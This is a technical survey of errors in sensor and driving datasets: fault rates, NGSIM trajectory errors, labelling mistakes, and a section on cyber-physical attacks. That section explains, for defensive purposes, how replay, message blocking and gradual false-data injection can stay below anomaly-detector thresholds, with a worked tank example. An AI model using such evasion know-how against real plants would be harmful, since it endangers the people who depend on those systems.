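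All four networks monitored the environment, and Sharma and colleagues say it is hard to generalise from four datasets. Factories usually power their sensors by wire and have technicians to service them, so a mass battery failure like the one at Berkeley is less likely there. But factory sensors may be exposed to heat, vibration and corrosive fluids, and calibration faults may matter more there than the conspicuous faults in this study. The 0.01% and 35% figures are useful as evidence of how widely the share can vary, but neither is a good default for a plant.

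Counting sensor faults more accurately requires recordings in which someone has marked every false reading. *Benchmark Datasets for Fault Detection and Classification in Sensor Data* (2016) reported that the field lacked a set of benchmark datasets built from real deployments and annotated point by point.

### From the rate of faults to the share of bad data

Suppose a sensor develops λ faults a year and each lasts for D years before someone repairs it. As long as the product is small, the share of that sensor's readings that are false is about

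f = λD.

If each sensor has one fault a year and each fault takes three days to repair, f is 3/365, or 0.8%. If 50 sensors fail independently, the share of time steps with at least one false reading is 1 − (1 − f)⁵⁰, or 34%, by the earlier formula for single readings. The table shows the results for other repair times, still at one fault per sensor per year.

| Time to repair | False readings from each sensor | Time steps with a false reading, 50 sensors |
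|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 3 days | 0.8% | 34% |
| 30 days | 8.2% | 99% |

Because f is a product, finding faults twice as fast lowers it as much as having half as many. Spikes add little to f because each one is so brief. In a log with one reading a minute, a single three-day fault spoils 4,320 readings, as many as one spike a day would spoil in almost 12 years.

Slow faults can be rare and still spoil a lot of data. Suppose a sensor drifts out of calibration once in ten years, and technicians find the drift at a yearly check. The drift will have lasted six months on average, so f is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. With 50 such sensors, 92% of time steps would include a reading from at least one miscalibrated sensor. Many of these errors would be small, and whether they matter depends on the model, but a count like Sharma and colleagues' would include none of them.

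The 34% in the table depends on the assumption that sensors fail independently. If all 50 always failed together, only 0.8% of time steps would be affected, and if no two faults ever overlapped, 41% would be. The Berkeley sensors came close to all failing together. Simultaneous failure leaves more of the log untouched but makes the bad stretch harder to recognise, because no healthy sensors are left for comparison. Sharma and colleagues could not use their neighbour method at Berkeley for this reason.

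Repairing a sensor doesn't correct the data it has already logged. If a technician replaces a faulty gauge after three days and nobody marks those days in the historian, every later export will include the false readings.

### Simulated and real faults

Researchers often add faults to clean data by formula, as Balaban and colleagues did with their actuator recordings. *Sensing the Unknowns* (Attarha and Förster, 2024) tested whether a detector trained on such data recognises real faults.

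Researchers damaged some cheap air-quality sensors and used others that had aged. One carbon dioxide sensor had been exposed to high temperature, and a humidity sensor had soil and debris on it. They labelled the readings using the accuracy stated in the manufacturer's datasheet, such as 5 percentage points for humidity. The real faults were mixtures of the kinds that simulations usually add one at a time. Ageing, for example, can shift a sensor's readings, change their scale and make them noisier all at once.

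Attarha and Förster then trained detectors on clean readings plus simulated faults, and tested them on the real faults. The table gives the accuracy of one type of detector, a support vector machine. The last row is for a detector trained on real faults.

| Faults in the training data | Humidity, degraded sensor | Humidity, dirty sensor | Temperature, aged sensor | CO₂, overheated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
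| Noise | 61% | 44% | 62% | 50% |
| Drift | 61% | 44% | 62% | 63% |
| Bias | 70% | 79% | 39% | 81% |
| Gain error | 79% | 78% | 61% | 88% |
| Noise, bias and gain error together | 84% | 83% | 66% | 89% |
| Real faults | 85% | 85% | 63% | 89% |

The detectors trained only on noise did even worse than their scores make it appear. Their accuracy equals their precision in all four tests, which, together with their F1 scores, implies that they put every reading in the same class. They scored 61% on the degraded humidity sensor only because 61% of the test readings belonged to that class. The detectors trained on the mixture did nearly as well as those trained on real faults. On temperature they did slightly better, but neither group scored far above the 62% that a detector would get by giving the same answer every time.

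This is decent evidence that a single simulated fault can be a poor substitute for a real one, but weaker evidence that the mixture solves the problem. The experiments used a few inexpensive sensors. For each type of fault, Attarha and Förster report the best result after trying different fault sizes, and someone with no real faults to compare against could not choose the size that way. Their results for a neural network are hard to interpret. For example, they report 86% accuracy on the degraded humidity sensor for one training set, which doesn't fit the precision and F1 score for the same run if the test data were the same as for the other detector.

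Sharma and colleagues' results suggest the same. When they added spikes to the data, the forecasting methods raised far more false alarms than the others, and the Markov model missed fewer weak spikes than the rules or the neighbour method. On the real spikes at the SensorScope stations, one-step forecasting did best and the Markov model found barely a third. Differences between the datasets may explain part of the reversal, since most of the tests with added faults used the lake data. Still, those tests would have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for the weather stations.

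### Errors in recorded vehicle trajectories

Researchers have checked a widely used road traffic dataset against the original video. The dataset comes from the Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM), which recorded every vehicle on several stretches of American road. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) described the NGSIM data as the most detailed and accurate collected in the field. On Interstate 80 near Berkeley, seven cameras on a 30-storey building filmed about 500 metres of motorway, and software extracted each vehicle's position from the video for every tenth of a second. Traffic researchers use these trajectories to fit car-following models, which predict how a driver speeds up or brakes in response to the vehicle ahead.

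Such models need speeds and accelerations, which have to be calculated from the positions x:

vₖ = (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/Δt,  aₖ = (xₖ₊₁ − 2xₖ + xₖ₋₁)/Δt²

When positions are recorded every 0.1 seconds, a single position that is wrong by 15 centimetres, about one pixel in the NGSIM video, changes the calculated speed by 1.5 metres per second and the calculated acceleration by up to 30 metres per second squared, about three times the acceleration of gravity. Smoothing reduces these jumps, but *Making NGSIM data usable for studies on traffic flow theory* (Montanino and Punzo, 2013) reports that the position errors in NGSIM were already massive and grew further when speed and acceleration were calculated from them.

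*Exploring the impact of microscopic features of traffic on macroscopic patterns* (Punzo, 2014) reports that in the first Interstate 80 recording, about 7% of the accelerations were below −5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, and 13% were above 3, which is very strong acceleration. In the same recording, 7% of vehicles at some point had a negative distance to the vehicle ahead, as if the two overlapped. Across all the NGSIM datasets, between 4.0% and 12.4% of leader-follower pairs had physically impossible spacing. Even so, Punzo found that only 5 of 19 journal studies that had used the trajectories since 2012 filtered them.

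Negative spacing does not always indicate an error. *Partial trajectory method to align and validate successive video cameras* (Coifman and Li, 2024) points out that one lane is more than 18 feet wide where the on-ramp joins, and that two vehicles sometimes drove side by side in it.

Checks for impossible values also miss errors that produce plausible ones. Coifman and Li (2022), in *A New Method for Validating and Generating Vehicle Trajectories*, therefore compared recorded trajectories with the source video. They took the same line of pixels along a lane from every frame and placed the lines side by side, so that each vehicle appeared as a slanting stripe. To check one vehicle, they shifted each line by the distance that vehicle had travelled according to the dataset. If the recorded trajectory is right, the stripe becomes flat, and any remaining bump is an error. The error in one truck's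 recorded position ranged from −1.2 to +7.3 metres within an 80-metre stretch, but this is a single example, not an estimate of the typical error.

Their 2024 paper traces some of the errors to the boundaries between camera views. The NGSIM team had tried to crop the views so that they met exactly, but most overlapped by a few pixels, and the software counted the overlapping strip twice. If the strip is 45 centimetres long, a car moving at 5 metres per second appears to cover 5.45 metres in the second when it crosses the boundary, which makes its measured speed 9% too high. The error occurs at the same spot for every vehicle, so averaging over more vehicles doesn't remove it but does make it visible. When Coifman and Li plotted the median speed of all vehicles against their position on the road, most lanes showed peaks near the camera boundaries. The scale also differed from camera to camera,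 with correction factors between 0.97 and 1.05.

They tracked the vehicles again by hand for one 15-minute period and aligned the cameras with a new aerial photograph. The speed peaks disappeared. The new data follow vehicles over a 14% longer distance and contain 23% more of them, partly because the original data left out vehicles that were already on the road when recording started or still there when it ended.

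### What the errors do to fitted driver models

Despite these large errors, Punzo's team found that the distributions of fitted car-following parameters did not differ significantly between the raw and reconstructed trajectories. They fitted a standard car-following model to each vehicle twice, once with each set of data. To reconstruct the trajectories, they removed outliers and noise, then rebuilt the missing pieces so that each vehicle covered the right distance, stayed within what a car can physically do and kept a possible gap to the vehicle ahead.

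Punzo attributes this to the model acting as a filter. Fitting matches the spacing between vehicles over the whole trajectory, and the model generates smooth motion, so it can't reproduce the jitter in the raw positions. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, Ossen and Hoogendoorn added random noise to synthetic trajectories and found a significant effect on the fitted models. They assumed that the errors were normally distributed and independent over time, but the differences between the raw and reconstructed NGSIM positions, which had a standard deviation of about half a metre, were neither. This may be another case in which simulated errors gave the wrong impression of real ones.

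Lane-changing models were more sensitive to the errors. Montanino and Punzo (2015), in *Trajectory data reconstruction and simulation-based validation against macroscopic traffic patterns*, found that the errors altered the distribution of the lane-changing parameters and the correlations between them. When they simulated the whole motorway, models fitted to the reconstructed data reproduced the observed congestion noticeably better, mainly because of lane changing. In an earlier presentation, Punzo had described the improvement as slight, and smaller than he expected from the size of the errors.

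The reconstructed trajectories in this comparison come from the same flawed record, and Montanino and Punzo acknowledge that they could not check them directly against the true ones. If a camera's scale is wrong by 3%, a smooth and physically possible trajectory can still be wrong by 3%, and comparing models fitted before and after reconstruction would not reveal the error. The comparison is good evidence that jitter and impossible jumps do little harm to this car-following model, but much weaker evidence about errors that survive the reconstruction. In *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (2017), Coifman and Li argue that no amount of cleaning or interpolation of the published data can correct its errors. A stronger test would fit the same models to the trajectories that Coifman and Li later extracted from the video.

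Newer recordings use better equipment but can have similar problems. Coifman and Li also applied their stripe method to two other video datasets, Cityflow and UA-DETRAC, and found trajectories they could improve in both. *Automatic vehicle trajectory data reconstruction at scale*, which focuses on video from traffic cameras, reports that noise and systematic sensing errors still limit the value of trajectory data, despite high-resolution cameras and in-vehicle radar and lidar. Filming from a drone avoids some of these errors, because a camera pointing straight down distorts positions less and vehicles hide each other less often. But if several cameras are needed to cover the road, the problem at the boundaries between their views remains.

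## Attacks on sensors, networks and stored records

A cyber-physical attack is deliberate interference with the sensors, actuators, network or stored data of a physical system. Many attacks look the same in a log as a broken gauge or a bad connection. But an attacker can choose when the false readings start and what shape they take, so the readings can pass checks that would catch an ordinary fault. An attack's effect on a training set depends mainly on where the attack entered and whether it changed the plant or only the recorded data.

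### Where an attack enters

The tank from the earlier example has a set point of 0.80 metres. A pump draws off water at a constant rate, and the inlet valve matches that rate when half open. The controller has integral action, so the level reading settles at the set point. The table shows the tank's settled state after each attack. The attack on the valve command adds 5 percentage points to the opening, and each of the others lowers the level value by 10 centimetres.

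| Point of attack | True level | Logged level | True valve opening | Logged valve command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 m | 0.80 m | 50% | 50% |
| Pressure at the gauge | 0.90 m | 0.80 m | 50% | 50% |
| Message from gauge to controller | 0.90 m | 0.80 m | 50% | 50% |
| Command from controller to valve | 0.80 m | 0.80 m | 50% | 45% |
| Values stored in the historian | 0.80 m | 0.70 m | 50% | 50% |
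| Exported file | 0.80 m | 0.70 m, in that copy only | 50% | 50% |

Once the tank settles at its new level after an attack on the gauge or its messages, its log is identical to that of a healthy tank. The only evidence of the attack is in the rows recorded while the tank took in an extra 100 litres, so a training set that starts an hour later contains none.

Attacks on the physical signal don't require access to any computer in the plant. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a transmitter that broadcasts fake GPS signals to steer a yacht off course. If the autopilot keeps the reported position on the planned route, the yacht's log will show it on course the whole way. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack on radar, in which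 the attacker records the radar's pulse and plays it back after an extra delay. A radar calculates distance as half the delay times the speed of light, so one extra microsecond makes an aircraft appear 150 metres farther away. The radar works correctly, but the false echo puts a wrong distance in the dataset.

Attacks on the historian or an exported file come too late to affect the controller. A change to the historian appears in every later export, while a change to one exported file affects only the models trained on that copy, and comparing that file with the historian would reveal it.

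Tantawy (2022), in *On the Elements of Datasets for Cyber Physical Systems Security*, proposes two checks that partly distinguish attacks from equipment faults. The first is whether the readings match what a model of the plant predicts from the commands. The second is whether the commands match what the control algorithm would produce from the readings. Tantawy treats a failure of the second check as a strong sign of an attack, and a failure of the first alone as a possible sign of broken equipment.

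In the tank example, the altered historian fails the second check, because a controller that had received 0.70 metres would have opened the valve further. But when the attack is on the gauge, its messages or the valve command, the controller responds correctly to the readings it receives. Only the plant model can then fail to fit, so the scheme would attribute the attack to broken equipment. Tantawy acknowledges elsewhere that physical data alone may not be enough to tell an attack from a failure, and recommends adding network traffic and computer logs to the dataset.

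### Whether the plant changes

An attack can do damage while every sensor reading in the log stays correct. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) simulate seven connected water tanks in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*. The operator measures the level only in tank 1, but the level that matters is in tank 6. An attack on the inflow commands keeps tank 1 within its alarm limit while tank 6 moves well away from its target. A dataset from this system would contain correct levels for tank 1 and false inflow commands, but no levels for tank 6.

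False readings can also lead operators to intervene in the plant. If an attacker makes a safe pressure look dangerous, the operators may shut the plant down unnecessarily. The log then pairs a false pressure with a real shutdown, which all the other sensors record correctly. If the attacker makes a dangerous pressure look safe, nobody intervenes and the log shows normal operation. Tantawy considers the second case more dangerous, though the first is easier to cause.

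Sometimes the recorded readings and commands are accurate, but an intruder issued the commands. Tantawy gives the example of someone switching a controller to manual mode and then increasing a motor's speed. That person could be an operator, or an intruder who has taken over the operator's workstation. The motor data and network traffic are the same in both cases, which can be distinguished only by checking the workstation's own log. A behavioural cloning dataset built from the plant data would include the intruder's command as an example of how to run the motor.

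### Standard models of tampering

Researchers usually describe tampering by comparing the value a device sent with the value that arrived. Let yₖ be the sensor's reading at step k and ỹₖ the reading that the controller receives and the historian stores. Let uₖ be the controller's command and ũₖ the command that reaches the actuator. Additive false data then means

ỹₖ = yₖ + aₖ,  ũₖ = uₖ + bₖ,

where the attacker chooses a and b for the channels within reach, and both are zero everywhere else. The form isn't restrictive, since any false reading equals the true one plus some difference. What distinguishes one attack from another is the shape of a or b over time. A constant a has the same formula as a sensor bias, and a slowly growing one has the same formula as drift.

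Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, model an offset that approaches its final size a∞ gradually:

aₖ₊₁ = βaₖ + (1 − β)a∞, with β between 0 and 1.

With β = 0.9 and a final offset of 10 centimetres, the reading is wrong by 1 centimetre after one step and by 6.5 after ten. A sudden offset might trigger an alarm even if the monitor would tolerate the same offset once the readings had settled.

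In a replay attack, the attacker records readings for a while and later substitutes them for the live ones:

ỹₖ = yₖ₋T,

where T is the number of steps between the recording and the playback. According to Teixeira and colleagues, the attacker needs no model of the plant for this. Playing back only some of the sensors may give the attack away, however, because the others still show what the plant is doing.

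The damage to a dataset also depends on which columns the attacker replays. If the log combines true commands with replayed readings, it can show a valve opening and the level not responding. If the attacker replays all the columns together, the rows misreport the hour they replace but still follow the plant's dynamics, because the plant did behave that way earlier. System identification would then count the earlier hour twice, which does little harm to the fit apart from the jumps at the start and end of the playback. The larger loss may be the true data from the replaced hour, when the plant could have been doing something unusual.

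An attacker can also block messages. If the controller then holds the last value, the record has the same form as an accidental dropout:

ỹₖ = yₛ, where s is the last step at which a reading arrived.

Teixeira and colleagues note that operators may mistake such an attack for a poor network connection. In their model, the attacker blocks each message at random with probability p. With p = 0.2, a fifth of the rows contain held values, mostly in runs of one or two steps, a pattern that a weak radio link could also produce. Tantawy points out that blocking the messages has no physical effect if the actuators hold their last good setting and nothing disturbs the plant.

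### Attacks that stay below the alarm threshold

A live monitor usually looks at the residual,

rₖ = ỹₖ − ŷₖ,

where ŷₖ is the model's prediction. It raises an alarm when some function of the residuals, f(r), exceeds a threshold τ. In the simplest test, f is the size of the latest residual. The chi-squared test for one sensor uses rₖ²/σ², where σ² is the residual's normal variance. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also remembers earlier residuals. A simplified version is

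Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b),

with an alarm when S exceeds the threshold. The allowance b lets ordinary noise drain out of the sum, while a run of moderate residuals builds up.

Anand and colleagues define an attack as stealthy if the detector's statistic f(r), computed from the residual r, never exceeds the alarm threshold τ. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) derives false signals that satisfy this condition for both the chi-squared and the CUSUM tests. The CUSUM is harder to exploit because its current value depends on all the readings since it started, which the attacker would need to know.

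A complete absence of alarms can be suspicious. A monitor that takes one reading a minute and gives a false alarm on 1% of readings will average about 14 false alarms a day. If they are independent, the chance of a day with none is about one in two million. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) therefore defines a stealthy attack as one that keeps the alarm rate at its normal level. An analyst who counts the alarms in the log will then find nothing unusual.

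To stay below the detection threshold, an attacker often has to falsify several channels at once. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor, whose speed limits the available torque. An attacker who changes only the speed reading may produce a combination that the motor can't reach, so the torque reading has to change too. They also calculate that, in a 14-node model of a power grid, an attacker must control two to six other actuators to hide an attack on one generator completely, depending on the generator. Stealthy corruption is therefore likely to affect several columns in the same rows and preserve the usual relationships between them, which makes comparing columns less useful for detecting it.

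These models generally describe a worst case. Anand and colleagues note that in much of the literature the attacker has full knowledge of the plant, the controller, the monitor and its threshold. In computer security, according to Tantawy, "stealthy" usually describes a different kind of attacker, who sends harmful values to the controller and normal-looking values to the operators. This attacker doesn't have to shape the harmful signal, but has to keep the two versions of events consistent. If the controller keeps its own log, comparing it with the operators' log can reveal the attack.

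### Why the same test fails as a cleaning step

Engineers often clean a log by running the plant's own anomaly test over it and deleting the rows where f(r) exceeds the threshold τ. If the model, threshold and data are the same as in live operation, this removes none of the rows recorded during a stealthy attack, because the attacker kept f(r) at or below τ.

Suppose the tank's monitor predicts each level from the previous reading plus the net inflow, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the new reading by more than 3 centimetres. An attacker lowers the level reading by 1 more centimetre every minute. The controller opens the inlet to compensate, and the extra 10 litres a minute raise the true level by 1 centimetre a minute. The figures below are in centimetres and leave out noise.

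| Minute | True level | Logged level | Predicted level | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 81 | −1 |
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 81 | −1 |
| 30 | 110 | 80 | 81 | −1 |

After half an hour the log is wrong by 30 centimetres, but no residual has come close to the threshold, because the monitor checks one-minute changes and each prediction starts from a reading that is already false. When the attack stops, the logged level jumps from 80 to about 110 centimetres and the monitor raises an alarm. A cleaning script with the same rule would then delete only the first correct reading after the attack and keep the 30 false ones.

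A stricter threshold removes more false rows, but also more healthy ones. If noise gives the residuals a standard deviation of half a centimetre, lowering the limit from 3 centimetres to 1 would remove about half the false rows and about 5% of the healthy ones. In a real log, the lost healthy rows would probably include start-ups and upsets, when models are least accurate.

A CUSUM test may do better. With an allowance of 0.5 centimetres and a threshold of 3, its sum would grow by 0.5 a minute and raise an alarm in the seventh minute. Someone cleaning the log afterwards can also compare totals. According to the meters, 300 litres more went in than came out over the half hour, which should have raised the level by 30 centimetres, but the logged level hasn't moved.

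An attacker who expected the CUSUM could falsify the level half as fast, so that the sum never grew. After an hour, the logged level would still be wrong by 30 centimetres, leaving 300 litres unaccounted for. But if about 500 litres a minute flow through the tank, an inflow meter that reads 1% high would produce the same discrepancy. The water balance therefore shows that the log contains an error, but not which column is wrong or whether anyone falsified it.

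A cleaning test is therefore more useful when it uses information the live monitor did not have, such as laboratory results, a second gauge or the controller's own log. It can also use physical laws that the monitor did not. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) studies attacks that inject as much false data as possible while holding the detector's output exactly at its threshold. These attacks do not account for the equations that link quantities across the grid, so a test based on those equations may find them.

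Learned detectors have a similar problem. Fang and colleagues consider anomaly detectors that learn from examples which sequences of readings are possible. These detectors miss an attack that replaces a vehicle's trajectory with another possible one, such as replacing the record of a car turning left at a junction with that of a car turning right. The resulting position error can be as large as the distance between the two possible trajectories that are farthest apart.

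Their remedy adds a second model, which predicts what an unattacked sensor would report about the vehicle's actual path. In their experiments, the protected system performed almost as well as one that had been told which sensors were under attack, provided the attacker did not know about the protection. But all of their models learn from unattacked data because, they argue, nobody can collect examples of every possible attack. Using this method to clean training data is therefore circular unless a stretch of the data is already known to be trustworthy. How little contamination can spoil a detector is a separate question, and some tampering has been proved to leave no trace in the data.

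### What known attacks did to the record

The best-known example of replay is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. Lu and colleagues describe how it could reprogram industrial controllers to change the frequency of converters in Iranian nuclear facilities. Teixeira and colleagues note that it could record and manipulate data in the control network, and they treat one of its operating modes as a replay that hides a physical attack. A data historian recording the replayed data would have stored normal operation throughout the sabotage, and anyone who later trained a detector on that archive would have had no reason to exclude those hours.

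Teixeira and colleagues also cite an experiment on an irrigation system, in which water was pumped out while false water-level measurements concealed the loss. As with Stuxnet, the log did not show the change in the plant, so a model fitted to that log would learn nothing from the event.

Interference with satellite navigation can corrupt the records of people who aren't the target. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, with much the same effect on the log as driving through a tunnel. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the log contains a complete track through places the vehicle never went. Ships and aircraft broadcast positions they usually get from satellite navigation, so a false position can also enter the databases of everyone who collects those broadcasts. A single transmitter can affect every receiver in range at once, and when it does, agreement between neighbouring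 ships is poor evidence that their positions are right.

Gradual spoofing is harder to notice. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a study of drone control, describes small deviations that each look safe but add up to a dangerous change of path. A false position that drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second will be 60 metres off after ten minutes, though no single step looks unusual for a flying drone.

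Attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 cut communication between at least 30 wind and solar farms and the companies that run the local distribution grids, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident-response teams. The attacker had damaged the devices that connected the farms to these companies. The farms kept generating electricity.

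The attack left a gap in the grid companies' data, and software that later fills the gap can corrupt the record. If a wind farm was producing 20 megawatts when the link failed and the export repeats the last value, the data will show 20 megawatts for the whole outage, whatever the wind did. If the export fills the gap with zeros, the data will show a shutdown that never happened.

On the same day, the attacker tried to destroy data at a large combined heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attacker also stopped several controllers at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. This shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but customers didn't lose heat or electricity. Because the turbine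 had actually stopped, sensor readings showing this would have been correct.

Maintenance was under way at the time, and the plant's staff at first wrongly blamed the shutdown on an error by a contractor's engineers. They reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of other attacks that day, and its analysis took more than three months. A dataset labelled in January from the plant's notes would probably have contained accurate readings falsely labelled as a maintenance error.

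Much of the evidence that could correct such a label was lost. To restart the plant quickly, the operators reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups, which also erased the controllers' logs. The attacker had damaged the device that provided access to the plant's network, and investigators could not recover any data from it. At the wind and solar farms, they could not recover complete logs from any of the compromised network gateways.

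Even with the right label, someone has to decide when the attack began. The plant's control systems came under attack at about 7:00, but CERT Polska found that the attacker was active in the network that day from about 5:30 until 10:10. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, while the attacker was still there. The attacker had also explored the network between 18 and 25 December. The data from that week are probably normal for a model of the turbine, but not for a detector that learns from network traffic, because they include the attacker's activity.

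### How often attacks corrupt training data

These cases show that attacks on operations happen, and Anand and colleagues mention others in Ukraine, elsewhere in Europe, Australia and Israel. But we can't calculate a rate from these incidents, because nobody knows how many plants were at risk or how many attacks went unnoticed. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Stuxnet had infected more than 60,000 computers by the time it was discovered, but that figure gives little indication of how many plants had false readings in their archives.

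Likelihood estimates in the theoretical literature also don't measure how often attacks occur. Anand and colleagues, for example, treat an attack as more likely if it requires control of fewer channels. That can help an engineer decide which generator to protect first, but it can't be used to predict whether attacks will happen once in ten years or once in a thousand.

The earlier formula for sensor faults, f = λD, can also estimate the share of logged time steps that attacks falsify. If a plant suffers one attack in ten years, an attack that falsifies the log for five hours affects 0.006% of the time steps in that period, and one that does so unnoticed for 30 days affects 0.8%. In a one-year log, an attack would have to continue for more than five weeks to reach 10%, the largest contamination budget in the experiments by Ozbek and colleagues. A budget of that size is a reasonable stress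 test, but for most plants it is probably far above the share that a short attack would falsify. A small share can still matter if the false rows are the only ones from an unusual operating condition.

Public attack datasets can't supply the missing rate. Tantawy explains that companies don't release data from real plants for security reasons, so researchers build laboratory systems and attack those. The share of attack rows therefore depends on the experimenters' schedule. The attacks are also simpler than a real attacker's might be. Most of the datasets Tantawy reviewed in 2022 used steps, pulses and ramps that did not depend on the plant, and none had the range of stealthy attacks he recommended. He also argues that a dataset of a stealthy attack should contain the false readings instead of the true ones, because those are what the operators would have seen. Such a dataset is deliberately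 corrupted, which is fine for testing a detector as long as the labels are right.

None of the incidents described above is a proven case of poisoning a real plant's training data, because none shows an intention to mislead a model. Stuxnet's replay concealed sabotage from the people and systems monitoring the plant at the time. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the Polish campaign as the first against the country's energy sector with a purely destructive objective. Any harm to a model later trained on records from these incidents would be a side effect.

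This is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare. The investigation at the smaller Polish plant started because a turbine stopped, and even then the staff first suspected a contractor. Changing a few weeks of stored readings would not stop any equipment. Months later, a detector might miss certain events or a controller might perform slightly worse, and engineers would have many ordinary explanations to consider first. If the plant kept no untouched copy of the data, they might never be able to show that anyone had changed it.

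## Annotation errors in driving data

People or labelling programs add labels to driving data after it is recorded, and an annotation error is a label that they get wrong, misplace or leave out. These errors can mislead a model trained on the data even if the images and laser scans are accurate and no one has tampered with them. Audits of public driving datasets have found many annotation errors, but the published rates are based on different measures and can't be compared directly.

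### How people and programs label a scene

Most labels for perception models are boxes around objects. A box is a rectangle in a camera image and a three-dimensional block with a position, size and heading in a lidar scan. Each box has a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian". In a sequence of frames, a track number links the boxes for the same object so that software can calculate the object's speed.

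Developers often pay outside companies to draw the bounding boxes. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at one centre for autonomous vehicles. The centre cuts its recordings into short scenes and sends them to a vendor for labelling. The centre's own expert auditors then check only some of the labels, because checking them all would cost too much.

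Software often does part of the annotation. A detector can propose boxes for people to correct, or a program can derive new labels from old ones. KITTI MoSeg, a set of 1,449 images from the widely used KITTI driving benchmark, was labeled the second way. Chan, Li and colleagues report in *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* that the dataset's creators converted three-dimensional boxes into flat ones and linked them across frames to estimate speeds. A converted box can mark a car that a bus hides from the camera.

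Researchers measure how well two boxes agree by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the ratio is 0.5, a common minimum for a match.

### The main kinds of error

| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | An object has no box | A motorcycle that appears briefly between other vehicles |
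| Phantom object | A box has no visible object in it | A box that remains after a car has disappeared behind a bus |
| Wrong class | The box is right but the name is wrong | A van marked "car" |
| Misplaced or mis-sized box | The box fits the object badly | A box that extends over the hidden half of a car |
| Broken track | The boxes for one object have a gap or change track number | One car that becomes two halfway through a scene |
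| Disagreement | Two sensors or two annotators give one object different labels | A lidar box that falls beside the pedestrian in the camera image |

Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues, in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, call the first four drops, spawns, flips and shifts.

It isn't always clear whether a label is wrong. When Chan and colleagues relabelled KITTI MoSeg under written rules, roughly 10% of the labels were still open to interpretation. One rule required a box if more than 20% of one side of a vehicle was visible, but an annotator who can't see the whole vehicle has to guess the percentage. Another allowed an error of 3 pixels, which can make the area of the smallest permitted box, 15 pixels square, 44% too large. Some cars were visible only through the windows of other cars.

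### Why annotators make mistakes

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. They sorted the annotation problems into 18 types in three groups.

| Group | Types of problem |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes, no feedback loop, privacy and compliance omissions, missing edge cases, selection bias, badly synchronised or calibrated sensors |
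| Accuracy | Wrong class, box errors, wrong level of detail, insufficient guidance, errors driven by bias |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators, ambiguous instructions, annotators who don't know the purpose, poor hand-offs between teams, limited review and logging, no common standards, misalignment between sensors |

Many of the causes of annotation errors lie in the instructions. One expert said that annotators should not have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Others described guidelines that did not specify which pedestrians were "relevant" or whether a person on a scooter counted. One project used a class list from the United States that did not include trams. Instructions can also lose detail as they pass from a carmaker through its suppliers to the annotators, who may never learn what the labels are for.

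Labelling programs can also cause annotation errors, because reviewers may accept a proposed box without checking it properly. If the program regularly misses distant cyclists, a hurried reviewer will probably miss them too. Several experts said that thorough manual review was too expensive.

The interviews are good evidence of where errors come from but not of how common they are. Saeeda and colleagues counted how often experts mentioned each problem and dropped any with three or fewer mentions, so a rare or little-known error could be missing from the list and still spoil a lot of data. Many of the 18 types, such as a missing feedback loop, are causes of wrong labels rather than wrong labels themselves. Four practitioners later reviewed the list and found it useful, but they didn't test it against a dataset.

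### What audits have counted

Two more audits measured annotation error rates in public datasets. Roboflow (2020), a computer-vision software company, checked a dataset from the online school Udacity. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled the pedestrians in part of KITTI.

| Dataset | Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
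| Udacity Dataset 2, 15,000 images | Roboflow, by hand | Images with any labelling problem | 4,986 (33%) |
| Lyft Level 5, 46 validation scenes | Kang and colleagues, by hand | Scenes in which they found errors | 32 (70%) |
| KITTI, 1,497 images with 896 pedestrian labels | Penquitt and colleagues, with crowd workers | Pedestrians with no box or a badly fitting one | 206 to 862 (18% to 49%) |
| KITTI MoSeg, 7,459 vehicle boxes | Chan and colleagues, by hand | Boxes with no visible vehicle, and duplicates | 630 (8.4%) |

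The first two rates look high because they are measured per image and per scene. If every image contained ten objects and annotators independently missed each one with a probability of 4%, about a third of the images would have at least one unlabeled object.

Roboflow found thousands of unlabelled vehicles and hundreds of unlabelled pedestrians in the Udacity set, as well as 217 images that contained objects but had no labels. It also found phantom, duplicate and greatly oversized boxes. VentureBeat reported that a company called Autti had labelled the images using both machine learning and human work. Udacity replied that the dataset was purely for teaching and that it had never described the labels as complete. The 33% figure is therefore poor evidence about the data carmakers use.

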